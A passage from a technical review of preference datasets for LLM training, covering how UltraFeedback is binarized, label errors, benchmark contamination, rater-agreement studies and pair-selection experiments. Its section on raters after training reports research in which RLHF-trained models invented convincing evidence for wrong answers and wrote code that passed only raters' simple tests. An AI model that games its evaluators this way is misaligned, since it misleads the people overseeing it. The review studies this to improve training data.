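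A developer who cared more about truthfulness could give it a larger weight. If truthfulness has weight $w$ and the other criteria have weight 1, A's total is $14 + 3w$ and B's is $11 + 5w$, so B scores higher only if $w$ is greater than 1.5. Equal weighting is also a decision about how much helpfulness can compensate for a factual error.

Other rules give different results for the same scores:

| Rule | Result |
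|---|---|
| Highest average | A chosen |
| Truthfulness must be 5 | B chosen |
| Honesty and truthfulness must both be 5 | Neither passes, so no pair |
| Helpfulness and instruction-following must both be at least 4 | A chosen |
| Average must lead by at least 0.5 | Pair dropped, because the lead is 0.25 |
| Highest overall score | Depends on a separate score |

The two rules that Dhillon and colleagues applied to different sets of prompts give different results for this pair. The truthfulness threshold of 5 makes B the chosen response, but adding the same threshold for honesty removes the pair because both responses scored 4 on honesty.

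The choice of the rejected response matters too. Suppose two more responses, C and D, have averages of 3.0 and 1.5. Under the averaging rule, A is the chosen response. If the rejected response is drawn at random from the other three, there is a one-in-three chance that it is B, and the pair then favours A's wrong date over B's right one. Always rejecting the lowest-scoring response would pair A with D and avoid this contrast, but the chosen response would still contain the wrong date.

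If the draw does pair A with B, standard DPO treats the pair the same as one in which A was better on every criterion, because it doesn't use the scores.

### The error in the overall scores

Argilla found a fault in UltraFeedback by sorting the chosen responses by score and reading examples. Some had the highest overall score, 10, even though GPT-4's written critique of them was very negative. The company found hundreds of such cases and later traced the problem to about 2,000 examples. It also noticed that high overall scores among the chosen responses seemed to be associated with less powerful models, which would make sense if some poor responses had received top scores by mistake.

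Under Zephyr's rule, a response wrongly given a 10 will usually become the chosen one, because no other response can score higher. Training then moves the model towards a response that the judge had criticised.

Argilla binarized the data again, using the average rating across the four criteria. The new dataset has about 63,600 pairs, one for nearly every prompt. In around 30,000 of some 63,000 cases, the chosen response was different from the one selected using the overall score.

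The scoring error could account for no more than 2,000 of the 30,000 changes, even if all 2,000 known problem examples came from different prompts. Most of the others must come from differences between the rules. GPT-4 gave the overall scores on a different scale, for a different task and without comparing the responses, and either rule may have to break a tie for first place. Two developers could therefore both say they had trained on UltraFeedback's preferred responses but have trained on different ones for almost half the prompts.

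Argilla then trained Notus-7B with Zephyr's recipe and starting model, changing only the preference data. The two models performed almost the same on two chat benchmarks judged by GPT-4. Notus won 91.42 per cent of its comparisons on AlpacaEval, against 90.60 for Zephyr, and scored 7.30 on MT-Bench, against 7.34. Tunstall and colleagues give an uncertainty of 1.03 points for Zephyr's AlpacaEval result, so the gap is too small to favour either rule. The two rules may often have chosen responses of similar quality, or the benchmarks may not measure what changed.

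Argilla's *Model Card for Notus 7B v1* says that Zephyr's developers ran an additional experiment to validate the averaging approach. It does not establish whether the overall scores, once corrected, would work better than the average. The Notus comparison cannot show this either, because it changed the rule and removed the effect of the faulty scores at the same time.

Cui and colleagues found that averaging gave their reward models a small advantage. They trained two versions on the same mix of datasets, one with UltraFeedback's averaged scores and one with its overall scores. Across four datasets, the averaged version predicted human choices correctly 71.0 per cent of the time, against 69.9 per cent for the overall-score version. Most of the gap came from WebGPT, a set of comparisons between answers to questions, where the figures were 65.2 and 62.0 per cent. The researchers suggest that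 separate criteria make the assessment more precise, and that scoring four responses together keeps the judge's standard consistent. The averaged scores have both advantages, so the experiment does not separate their effects.

### Test questions in the training data

Another problem is that UltraFeedback included questions from TruthfulQA, which developers also use to test whether a model has become more truthful. The questions provide useful comparisons between true and false answers, but a model trained on them may do well on the test without having become more truthful in general.

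Cui and colleagues checked for overlap with three chat test sets by searching for matching 13-word sequences, and removed 48 prompts. They did not examine other test sets thoroughly, and advised users of the data to run their own checks. Tunstall and colleagues nevertheless included TruthfulQA among their tests for whether training had damaged Zephyr's reasoning or truthfulness.

After researchers at the Allen Institute for AI pointed out the overlap, Argilla warned that the TruthfulQA results for both Zephyr and Notus were probably inaccurate. It then released a version of its dataset without the TruthfulQA prompts. This makes TruthfulQA usable as a test again, but it also removes prompts that Cui and colleagues chose specifically to teach truthfulness.

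Kim and Lee (2026), in *MAPES*, measured the overlap between TruthfulQA and a binarized version of UltraFeedback with about 55,000 pairs. Of the 817 questions in TruthfulQA's multiple-choice test, 747 (91 per cent) appear word for word among the training prompts, and they make up a little over 1 per cent of those prompts.

Kim and Lee's own training pool contained 576 of the test questions, so they also tested one of their models on only the 241 questions outside it. On the measure with a single correct answer per question, the model scored 44.81 on those questions and 43.33 on the full test, so there is no sign that seeing the questions inflated its score. But this result covers only one model, and the 241 questions may be easier or harder than the others, so it does not validate the earlier results for Zephyr and Notus.

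### Which criterion separates the pairs

A dataset can have a truthfulness score for every response and still contain few pairs that differ mainly in truthfulness. Kim and Lee's work allows a rough count of such pairs because they assigned every pair to one criterion. They needed to do this to train a separate set of added parameters for each criterion and then merge the sets.

They started with the binarized pairs and kept 43,080 that had complete ratings, an overall preference for the chosen response and no more than 6,000 tokens. For each pair, they subtracted the rejected response's score from the chosen response's score on every criterion. The pair went to the criterion with the largest positive gap. This left 37,663 pairs:

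| Criterion with the largest gap | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 14,169 | 37.6% |
| Honesty | 11,393 | 30.2% |
| Instruction-following | 6,352 | 16.9% |
| Truthfulness | 5,749 | 15.3% |

The counts depend partly on how the method breaks ties. When criteria tied for the largest gap, Kim and Lee assigned the pair to whichever came first in a fixed order: helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness, instruction-following. This inflates the count for helpfulness, and ties are likely to be common because the scores run only from 1 to 5. Pairs in which truthfulness ties with helpfulness or honesty are never counted under truthfulness, so it may share the largest gap in many more pairs than the table shows.

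Even so, the table shows that truthfulness alone had the largest gap in at most 5,749 pairs, or about 15 per cent. Instruction-following has a higher count even though no ties were counted towards it. A model trained on these pairs therefore gets relatively few examples in which truthfulness is clearly the main difference, and many in which a truthful response is also more helpful or more confident.

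In the 5,417 pairs that Kim and Lee discarded at this step, the chosen response had won the overall preference without scoring higher on any of the four criteria. Averaging the four scores could not produce this result, because a higher average requires a higher score on at least one criterion. The labels of these pairs, about one in eight of those that passed the first filters, therefore reflect something that the four scores do not contain, which could be another quality or noise in the judge's overall scores.

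Assigning pairs by their largest positive gap can also hide a conflict. If the Berlin Wall pair entered the pool with A as the chosen response, the rule would classify it as a helpfulness pair because of its +2 gap, despite a truthfulness gap of −2. The truthfulness gap would even increase the pair's weight in training. Kim and Lee give more weight to a pair when its largest gap is well above the average of the other three, and A's factual error lowers that average.

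To stop helpfulness from dominating, the researchers cut every group to the size of the smallest. After they had set aside 2,000 pairs for validation, this left 5,457 pairs per criterion and 21,828 in total. Balancing gives truthfulness as many pairs as helpfulness, but it discards almost two fifths of the remaining data.

### Later pipelines

Tülu 3, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2024, uses an updated form of the UltraFeedback pipeline with newer models. It collects responses from a pool of 24 models, adds on-policy responses from the Tülu 3 SFT model, and uses GPT-4o to rate them on the same four criteria. The response with the highest average becomes the chosen one, and a random response with a lower average becomes the rejected one. Because the rule uses averages, helpfulness can still make up for an error, so the scores in the Berlin Wall example would again make A the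 chosen response.

The preference labels for Skywork-Reward-V2, a family of reward models from 2025, are based on human judgments instead of an average of rubric scores. Its developers assembled 40 million preference pairs and trained the models on 26 million of them. People first checked the labels of a small part of the data. Language models then labelled and filtered the much larger remainder, using the verified labels as guidance. If the people checking labels consistently put accuracy before detail, that priority can spread through the whole dataset, as can any mistake they make consistently.

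Reward models trained on other data can also help show what UltraFeedback's binarized labels favour. *Helpful or Safe?* (2026) describes a test in which three automatic scorers compared the responses in 500 random pairs. The 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model, whose training data did not include UltraFeedback, scored the chosen response higher in 73.0 per cent of pairs. ArmoRM, a general-purpose scorer, did so in 74.6 per cent. But ArmoRM's safety score alone agreed with the labels in only 45.2 per cent of pairs, slightly below chance. None of UltraFeedback's four criteria covers safety, and Cui and colleagues did not deliberately include conversations about it. When the more helpful response is also the riskier one, binarization must still label one response as chosen, using scores that do not account for the risk.

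## Agreement studies: whether raters measure the criterion they are given

In an agreement study, several raters judge the same responses, and researchers count how often their judgments match. High agreement shows that the raters apply a similar standard, so a new rater would probably produce similar labels. But raters can share a mistake, so high agreement does not show that they are applying the rubric's standard or that their labels are right.

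Tests can establish whether a program works, so raters' judgments of programs can be checked for accuracy as well as agreement. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked students of computing and electronic engineering to judge a language model's programs. The students' verdicts correlated at 0.63 with one another, but only at 0.49 with whether the programs passed the full set of tests. They correlated better, at 0.59, with whether the programs passed just the two easiest tests. The students were fairly consistent, but they measured something closer to whether a program works on simple inputs than to whether it is correct.

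### How chance and ties affect the figures

Some matches happen by luck. Two raters who pick at random between two responses agree half the time. If they can also declare a tie, they agree a third of the time. A common correction for this is

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement that chance alone would produce. The result is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. Anthropic's researchers matched their crowdworkers on about 63 per cent of comparisons, which gives a $\kappa$ of 0.26 if chance is 50 per cent. In UltraFeedback's own check, GPT-4 matched individual annotators on only 59.7 per cent, but that check allowed ties, so $\kappa$ is about 0.40. The lower percentage represents better agreement.

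The treatment of ties can change a figure even more. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) collected judgments of the same pairs in two ways. In one task, raters scored each response separately from 1 to 7, and the researchers inferred a preference from the two scores. In the other, raters saw both responses and either chose one or called them equal. The two methods gave different results in almost 60 per cent of cases, both for people (500 comparisons) and for GPT-3.5-Turbo (about 42,000).

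Most of these mismatches involve a tie. For the human raters, the methods produced opposite winners in 14.2 per cent of comparisons. In another 45 per cent, one method produced a winner and the other a tie. The table shows how much the agreement figure for the human data depends on the rule for ties. The chance level accounts for how often each method produced each verdict.

| Rule for ties | Agreement | Chance level |
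|---|---|---|
| A tie matches only another tie | 40.6% | 33% |
| Half credit if only one verdict is a tie | 63.1% | 56% |
| Leave out pairs with a tie on either side | 65.8% | 50% |

The last row matters most for preference training, which normally uses only pairs with a winner. About a third of those pairs had a different winner under the other method. Different people did the two tasks, so part of this is ordinary disagreement between people. But GPT-3.5-Turbo did both tasks, and its two judgements picked opposite winners in 38 per cent of the pairs where both picked a winner.

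Scoring two responses side by side also gave different results from scoring them separately in 58 per cent of 500 comparisons. UltraFeedback's criterion scores were given to four responses together and its overall scores to each response alone, which may help explain why the two kinds of score so often select different responses.

Bansal and colleagues suggest that raters attend to different qualities when scoring responses than when comparing them, but they do not establish which qualities. According to their abstract, raters reward density when scoring and accuracy when comparing. In an example they discuss, however, raters preferred the dense response when comparing and penalised it when scoring.

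Which training data looked better also depended on whether people judged the results by comparing or scoring them. The researchers trained one reward model on comparisons and another on scores, then used each to pick the best of 64 responses. When people compared the results, the model trained on comparisons improved the win rate by 11.2 points and the one trained on scores by 5.3. When people scored them, the gains were 4.3 points for the model trained on comparisons and 5.0 for the one trained on scores.

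### What UltraFeedback's check measured

Cui and colleagues asked three students to judge 400 pairs, 100 each from UltraFeedback and three chat test sets, as a win, a tie or a loss. GPT-4 agreed with individual annotators 59.7 per cent of the time on average, and the annotators agreed with each other 54.7 to 58.1 per cent of the time. With 400 pairs, each figure has a margin of error of about five points, so GPT-4 agreed with the annotators about as often as they agreed with each other.

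GPT-4 agreed with the majority of the three annotators 68.6 per cent of the time. Each annotator agreed with the majority of the other judges, including GPT-4, 60.3 to 63.3 per cent of the time, so the figures are not directly comparable.

These results support using GPT-4 in place of a single annotator for an overall verdict. They do not test the four criteria, because the annotators judged only which response was better. A truthfulness score of 5 could be unreliable even if GPT-4 and the annotators usually preferred the same response.

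Similar average win rates can also hide disagreement between GPT-4 and human raters, when differences in opposite directions largely cancel out. The researchers compared GPT-4's verdicts with the human majority's on 266 pairs from the chat test sets, leaving out those on which all three annotators disagreed. The researchers' model had an average win rate of 67.3 per cent according to GPT-4 and 64.3 per cent according to the human majority. But the human figure was 11 percentage points higher than GPT-4's on Evol-Instruct prompts and almost 15 points lower on UltraChat prompts.

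GPT-4 and the annotators also disagreed on reasoning tasks (coding, mathematics and logic). GPT-4 declared fewer ties and gave Cui and colleagues' model more losses. To check these verdicts, the researchers asked another expert to determine the correct answers. Their model won if it alone was right, and tied if both models were right or both were wrong. The result was 42.1 per cent wins, 26.3 per cent ties and 31.6 per cent losses, close to the annotators' verdicts.

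The expert's result suggests that GPT-4 often named a winner when the two answers were equally right or wrong. That could be reasonable if one answer had clearer or more valid steps, but the resulting pair would not teach a model which final answer is correct. The comparison also uses only the totals for wins, ties and losses, so the human majority could have matched those totals and still have been wrong about many individual pairs.

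### When one criterion leaks into another

A rater who scores one criterion may respond to another. Cui and colleagues publish an example in which a user asks for the general consensus on the best time to take vitamin D supplements. GPT-4 scored four responses for instruction-following alone:

| Model that wrote the response | Approximate length | Score | GPT-4's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-40B-Instruct | 50 words | 3 | Lacks detail and leaves out relevant factors |
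| GPT-4 | 100 words | 4 | Could give more detail about those factors |
| UltraLM-13B | 180 words | 5 | Gives a consensus and considers individual factors |
| LLaMA2-70B-Chat | 290 words | 5 | Covers the question comprehensively |

The shortest response answers the question by recommending the morning or afternoon. The user set no minimum length and did not ask for a list of factors, but GPT-4 deducted points for missing detail. Cui and colleagues present this as an accurate judgment, which is defensible because the best time may depend on meals and other circumstances. But detail also raises the helpfulness score, so it counts twice when a developer averages the criteria. A filter for high instruction-following scores would also favour the longer responses here, though one example cannot show how common this is.

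Correlations between criteria, such as the 0.94 between correctness and helpfulness in HelpSteer2, suggest a wider problem, but they do not show whether an overall impression shaped both scores. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested for this effect directly by showing crowdworkers some responses that a model had written for a different prompt. The swap made these responses irrelevant but added no factual errors, and the crowdworkers were told to judge facts regardless of the request.

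The crowdworkers correctly marked these responses as less relevant. They also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in them, although their ratings for repetition, refusal and formatting did not get worse. A poor overall impression apparently affected their ratings on criteria that should not have changed. The crowdworkers' chance-corrected agreement was still fairly good for factual errors, at 0.64, and was 0.94 for refusals, which are much easier to recognise.

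Factual errors had much less influence on overall scores. A second group of crowdworkers rated the responses from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important, and Hosking and colleagues estimated how much each type of error lowered these ratings. Refusing a reasonable request lowered them most, while stating false facts or misrepresenting information in the request lowered them much less. The tasks were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, in which a reader may not notice a false detail without looking it up.

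In one study, the tone of a response affected whether crowdworkers noticed its errors. The researchers instructed models to respond either cautiously or assertively, and hid these instructions from the crowdworkers. They estimated the true error rates by checking 300 examples for each type of error themselves. The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, but they missed more in assertive responses and fewer in cautious ones. They reported more factual errors in cautious responses than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer. Cautious responses tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong. The researchers acknowledge that their own labels were not strictly unbiased.

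Assertiveness also had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality scores. This would be less of a problem for truthfulness if models sounded assertive only when they had good grounds for confidence. *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (2024) found a correlation of only 0.064 between how assertive a model's explanations sounded and the model's internal certainty, although the automatic measure of assertiveness matched human perception reasonably well, with a correlation of 0.55. The researchers had prompted for explanations at different levels of assertiveness, which may partly explain the weak correlation with certainty.

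Training on overall preferences could therefore make a model more assertive without making it more accurate. Hosking and colleagues offer preliminary evidence of this. Llama 2 13B, which was trained with reinforcement learning on human preferences, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B at the same rated quality. But the two models differ in many other ways, so this training may not explain the difference.

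### Raters after a model has trained on their approval

Raters may judge less accurately after a model has been trained to win their approval. Wen and colleagues tested this by measuring raters' accuracy before and after the model's training, on questions with known answers. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Raters had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, the model wrote a program, and raters had ten minutes to judge it and could run their own tests.

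The researchers trained two versions of the question-answering model, one with a reward model based on human judgments of arguments about such passages and the other with a reward model based on preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests. Training barely changed how often the models were correct, but raters approved of their answers 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points more often.

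| Task and reward | Raters' error rate, before and after | Share of wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Guessing between two answers would give an error rate of 50 per cent, so raters in the first row did worse than chance. After training, the question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the few tests that raters tried. One of its programs passed all the rater's tests but only 26.8 per cent of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3 per cent of the full set, but often failed the first test that raters tried.

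These results depend on an unusual training setup. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that it cut most passages very short. In 86 to 88 per cent of the examples, the remaining text was not enough to answer the question. The reward model was not given the passage, so it could reward a persuasive argument but could not check it against the text. The code also cut off about a third of the programming problems.

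Chandna and colleagues repeated the Chatbot Arena version with full passages, a newer model and a prompt to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent. To isolate the effect of the missing text, they kept the new model and prompt but cut the passages short again and withheld them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. Missing text explains why the model failed to learn the right answers, but the model or prompt also contributed to the original result.

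The critics did not repeat the human study or retrain the models for the other two settings. Wen's team replied that it had left the information out deliberately, because real raters often cannot check a long source either. The criticism substantially weakens the claim that ordinary training makes models mislead people, but it does not invalidate the measurements of the raters. They had the passage in front of them and earned more for correct judgments, yet still approved most of the wrong answers from the trained models.

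### Whether voting, tools and reference answers help

Developers can use trained and paid experts or carefully aggregate several raters' judgments, as Hosking and colleagues suggest, instead of relying on one hurried rater. Other researchers add tools or reference answers. How much each method helps depends on the kind of error.

Voting removes mistakes that raters make independently, but it reinforces a mistake that most of them make. Suppose each of three raters independently approves a wrong answer with probability $q$. The majority then approves it with probability $q^2(3-2q)$, which is lower than $q$ only when $q$ is below one half. Applying this formula to the approval rates that Wen and colleagues measured gives the following results:

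| Task and reward | Before training: one rater, majority of three | After training: one rater, majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of arguments | 41%, 37% | 65%, 72% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena | 47%, 45% | 70%, 79% |
| Programming | 30%, 21% | 48%, 47% |

The calculation assumes that every wrong answer is equally convincing, which is unlikely, but it still shows why the result is not evidence of accuracy when GPT-4 agrees more with a majority than with single annotators. A majority vote can be a more stable measure of what people find convincing.

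Tools help raters if they test the criterion. The programming raters could run code, and they spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests on the trained model's programs, but their error rate still rose. In a pilot study, raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, while the full test set averaged 34 per problem. When Wen and colleagues used correctness as the training reward, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled raters far less often.

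Access to the source can also help an LLM judge. To check their analysis of the shortened passages, Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full versions. It identified the correct answer for 95 per cent of the training questions and 92 per cent of the validation questions. Its task was easier than the human raters' because it did not have to resist a model's argument for the wrong answer.

Reference answers can reveal errors in existing labels. Lee and colleagues had GPT-4o write a reference answer for each UltraFeedback prompt, measured how similar each response was to it, and looked for prompts where these similarity scores conflicted with the original ratings. One prompt asked who sings "Jim Dandy to the Rescue" in the film *Overboard*, and requested a short answer that was not part of a sentence. The correct answer was LaVern Baker.

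| Response | UltraFeedback score | Similarity to the reference |
|---|---|---|
| "Cher", followed by an unrelated question and answer | 3.25 | 0.22 |
| "LaVern Baker" | 2.75 | 1.00 |
| "Mr. Featherstone", followed by unrelated questions and answers | 3.00 | 0.08 |
| "Adam Sandler", with a stated confidence of 70 per cent | 2.50 | 0.11 |

Only the second response gave the right name, and it followed the requested format exactly. But "Cher" had the highest score, so selecting by score would make it the chosen response and could make the correct answer the rejected one.

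Lee and colleagues also tested whether correcting such labels improved training. They took the 1 per cent of prompts where the two kinds of score matched least and trained models on either the original labels or labels based on similarity. The similarity labels gave better results on six of eight measures, but most differences were small, and on one benchmark the original labels gave a result 2.8 points higher.

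Similarity to a reference is most useful when a question has one short answer. For an open question, a true and helpful response can differ from the reference, and a false one can share most of its wording. The reference may also be wrong, since a language model wrote it.

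## Training experiments on which pairs to keep

Training experiments test what a model learns from the raters' labels, which agreement studies do not show. Researchers train copies of one model the same way on different sets of pairs and compare the results. In many of these experiments, a small selected set produces a better model than a larger unfiltered set. The results conflict on which pairs to select. Some favour pairs with a high-quality chosen response, while others suggest that the difference between the two responses matters more. Many of the studies measure success with LLM judges, which may favour the same kinds of response as the models that selected the data.

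### The quality of the chosen response

He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *AIR* that preference pairs with higher-quality chosen responses trained a much better model. They collected responses from 17 open models and had Llama 3.1 70B score each one from 0 to 9. They then used DPO to train the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 SFT model on sets of pairs with similar margins between the chosen and rejected scores but different chosen scores. The model trained on pairs whose chosen response scored at least 8 averaged 9.35 points higher across six benchmarks than the model trained on pairs whose chosen response scored at most 6. The difference reached 17.1 points on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user prompts on which GPT-4 judges the answers.

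Morimura, Sakamoto and colleagues (2024) offer an explanation based on the DPO gradient in *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization*. Training on a bad pair can make a good rejected response less likely or a poor chosen response more likely. They argue that the second error is worse because the probabilities of all responses must add up to one.

For example, suppose a model has ten good answers to a prompt, each with a probability of 6 per cent, and one poor answer with a probability of 10 per cent. If training halves the probability of one good answer and the other responses grow in proportion, the combined probability of the good answers falls from 60 to about 59 per cent. If training instead raises the poor answer to 40 per cent and the other responses shrink in proportion, the combined probability of the good answers falls to 40 per cent.

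The argument assumes that training makes the chosen response more likely. Under DPO, both responses can become less likely, in which case a poor chosen response does less damage than the example suggests.

Morimura and colleagues' method, filtered DPO, rechecks the data as the model improves. Before each pass through the data, the model writes its own response to every prompt, and a reward model scores it. If the model's response scores higher than the chosen one, the method discards the pair. In tests on small Pythia models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained this way on an equal mix of better and poorer pairs did about as well as one trained with ordinary DPO on the better pairs alone.

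They also tested a 2.8-billion-parameter model on HH-RLHF prompts, with a quarter of the responses from the dataset and the rest from the SFT model. GPT-4o compared the trained models' answers with those of the SFT model:

| Data | Win rate, ordinary DPO | Win rate, filtered DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 54.3% | 62.8% |
| Harmlessness | 89.1% | 94.4% |

The researchers mainly measured success by a large reward model's scores, which also improved. But the same reward model had labelled the training pairs, so the GPT-4o comparison is better evidence.

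### How far apart the responses should be

He and colleagues also compared score gaps of different sizes. Gaps of 2 or 3 points gave the best results, beating one-point gaps by 1.29 points on average and gaps of 4 or more by 5.42. A one-point gap may be noise in the judge's scores, and a very wide gap may teach the model only to avoid mistakes it rarely makes.

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, studied differences in reward-model score among responses from a single model. They used four versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B and sampled up to 200 responses to each UltraFeedback prompt. A common rule pairs the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one. Under this rule, the trained models' results fluctuated or declined as the number of samples grew, even though more samples should provide better pairs to choose from.

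To find out why, the researchers marked seven positions in the range of response scores for each prompt: the lowest, the highest, the mean, and one and two standard deviations on either side of the mean. They trained four models on each of the 21 possible types of pair, producing 84 trained models. The best choice for the rejected response was usually the one two standard deviations below the mean, not the lowest-scoring one.

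They measured success by length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, where a GPT-4 model compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with a reference model's answers. Llama 3 8B Instruct reached 48.18 per cent when the chosen response was two standard deviations above the mean and the rejected response two below, about 3 points more than when the pairs were the highest- and lowest-scoring responses. It reached only 34.63 per cent when the rejected response was instead one deviation above the mean. Pairing the highest with the lowest produced the lowest training loss, which the researchers think may be a sign of overfitting.

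The exact position of the rejected response probably matters less than avoiding the extreme. For practical use, Xiao and colleagues replace the response two standard deviations below the mean with the lowest-scoring of five random responses. If scores follow a normal distribution, the lowest of five is only about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean on average, while the lowest of 200 is about 2.7 below. With this substitute, results still improved, up to a point, as the researchers chose the best response from a larger sample.

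Xiao and colleagues recommend pairing responses with a wide gap in score, and He and colleagues recommend a moderate gap, but they used different kinds of responses. Xiao and colleagues took all the responses to a prompt from one model, so even two responses four standard deviations apart may both be coherent. He and colleagues used responses from 17 models of varying ability, so a four-point gap may separate a good answer from a broken one. The prompts may also have differed between He and colleagues' groups, because many prompts have no pair of responses four points apart.

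In *Less is More*, Deng and colleagues (2025) select the 10 per cent of UltraFeedback with the largest margins. This seems to contradict Lee and colleagues' rule, which excludes prompts whose responses differ most in score, and He and colleagues' finding that prompts with low score variance work better. But gaps of 0 and 1 were the most common in He and colleagues' data. If other datasets are similar, favouring larger margins may help mainly by removing near-ties, while a rule against high variance removes contrasts that are too obvious.

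### Difficult pairs and forgetting

Selective DPO, from *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (Gao and colleagues, 2025), selects pairs by difficulty instead, removing those that are too hard for the model being trained. Hard and mislabelled pairs can dominate training because of how DPO weights them. A difficulty filter removes both, but it may also remove the pairs that would teach the model something new.

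Difficulty also affects the alignment tax, the loss of existing skills that training on preferences can cause. Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, looked for pairs that cause it. They measured how strongly the starting model already favoured one response in each pair, using the average log-probability per token. They divided HH-RLHF into five equal groups by this measure and trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on each.

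Training on the pairs where the model had the strongest initial preferences lowered its scores by an average of 3.48 points across tests of knowledge, instruction-following, reasoning, code and mathematics, compared with 0.08 for the pairs where its preferences were weakest. If the model already strongly favours the chosen response, further training changes its parameters without teaching it much. If it strongly favours the rejected response, training has to change them a lot to reverse that preference. A difficulty filter would remove only the second kind of pair, whereas Kim and colleagues' rule for Llama penalises the first kind three times as heavily as the second.

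A difference in length caused forgetting too. Let $\bar r_w$ and $\bar r_l$ be the average log-ratios per token for the chosen and rejected responses, $\bar r$ the mean of the two, $\Delta\ell$ the difference in length and $\bar\ell$ the average length. The gap that DPO tries to widen is then

$$h(y_w) - h(y_l) = \bar r\,\Delta\ell + (\bar r_w - \bar r_l)\,\bar\ell$$

The first term depends on length, and the second on how differently training has changed the token probabilities in the two responses. If the chosen response has 300 tokens, the rejected one has 100, and every token in both has a log-ratio of 0.01, the gap is 2 and comes entirely from length. The model has reduced the loss without learning to distinguish the content of the two responses.

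Kim and colleagues combined these two measures with a third, which penalises pairs whose vocabulary resembles that of general test material. They kept the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest total risk. The table shows their results for Llama on the harmlessness data. Preference accuracy is the share of held-out human comparisons in which the model gives the chosen response the higher probability.

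| Training pairs | Change in general tests | Change in preference accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All | −5.42 | +8.67 |
| Random 5% | −1.08 | +7.00 |
| Selected 5% | −0.93 | +10.82 |

Most of the protection against forgetting came from training on less data, since a random 5 per cent of the pairs did almost as well on the general tests. The selection rule mainly improved what the model learned from the pairs. No LLM judge scored these results, but preference accuracy partly depends on length, because the probability of a whole response falls with every added token.

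### Cleaning datasets with several signals

Developers can also start with a finished dataset and remove pairs whose labels look doubtful. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) used an independent reward model to score the responses in five public datasets. In four of them, including UltraFeedback and HelpSteer, the chosen response outscored the rejected one in only 70 to 80 per cent of pairs. The fifth, which contained only code, had fewer disagreements between scores and labels, perhaps because missing features and syntax errors are easier to recognise. A second reward model gave broadly similar results. A disagreement does not prove the label wrong, because reward models make mistakes too.

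The researchers used these scores to build a new mixture, UltraMix. Their first version kept pairs with well-written prompts and more than minimal difficulty. The chosen response also had to outscore the rejected one and not be among the lowest-scoring. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on this version averaged 54.16 across 14 benchmarks, barely above the 53.96 from TuluDPO, the best existing dataset, and did worse than with TuluDPO on instruction-following and code.

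The filters had changed the balance of tasks as well as the quality of the data, leaving too few reasoning problems and requests for information. The researchers first added 17,000 mathematics and code pairs, which raised the average to 55.36. They then added 3,000 information and reasoning pairs, including some with prompts of only average quality. The average rose to 56.04, and 13 of the 14 scores improved.

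The final mixture has 190,000 pairs, 30 per cent fewer than TuluDPO, and gave the highest average score for all eight models the researchers trained. They found that no single filter was enough. A developer who applies a strict quality threshold should therefore check which kinds of prompts it removes.

In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) compared 13 cleaning methods on four datasets. They trained Llama 3 8B on each cleaned version, then scored its answers with a reward model they had not used for cleaning. The table shows some of the average scores, which are comparable only within a column.

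| Treatment | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Remove pairs whose label GPT-4o disputes | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| Remove pairs whose label most of six reward models dispute | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Reverse the labels of those same pairs | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |

Removing the pairs that a majority of reward models disputed gave the highest score on every dataset, although the gain on UltraFeedback was small. Reversing their labels was worse every time. Yeh and Li read 50 of the disputed pairs from HelpSteer2 and found that many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions without any product data. Both responses to such a prompt are likely to be generic or invented, so training on the pair helps little whichever response is labeled as better.

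### Whether quality or difference matters more

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng and colleagues, 2025) argues that the relative difference between two responses matters more than their absolute quality, so pairs of weak responses can still improve a stronger model. Dolci, the training data for Olmo 3, applies this idea by pairing responses from Qwen3 32B with responses from Qwen3 0.6B. Training on these pairs improved Olmo 3, while training it to imitate the Qwen3 32B responses did not.

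In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) compared this rule with eight others on the UltraFeedback prompts. They generated responses with 30 models and trained the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 SFT model on the pairs each rule selected. An LLM judge decided which response in a pair was better by averaging its scores on UltraFeedback's four criteria, except under the Qwen3 rule, which labels pairs by model size.

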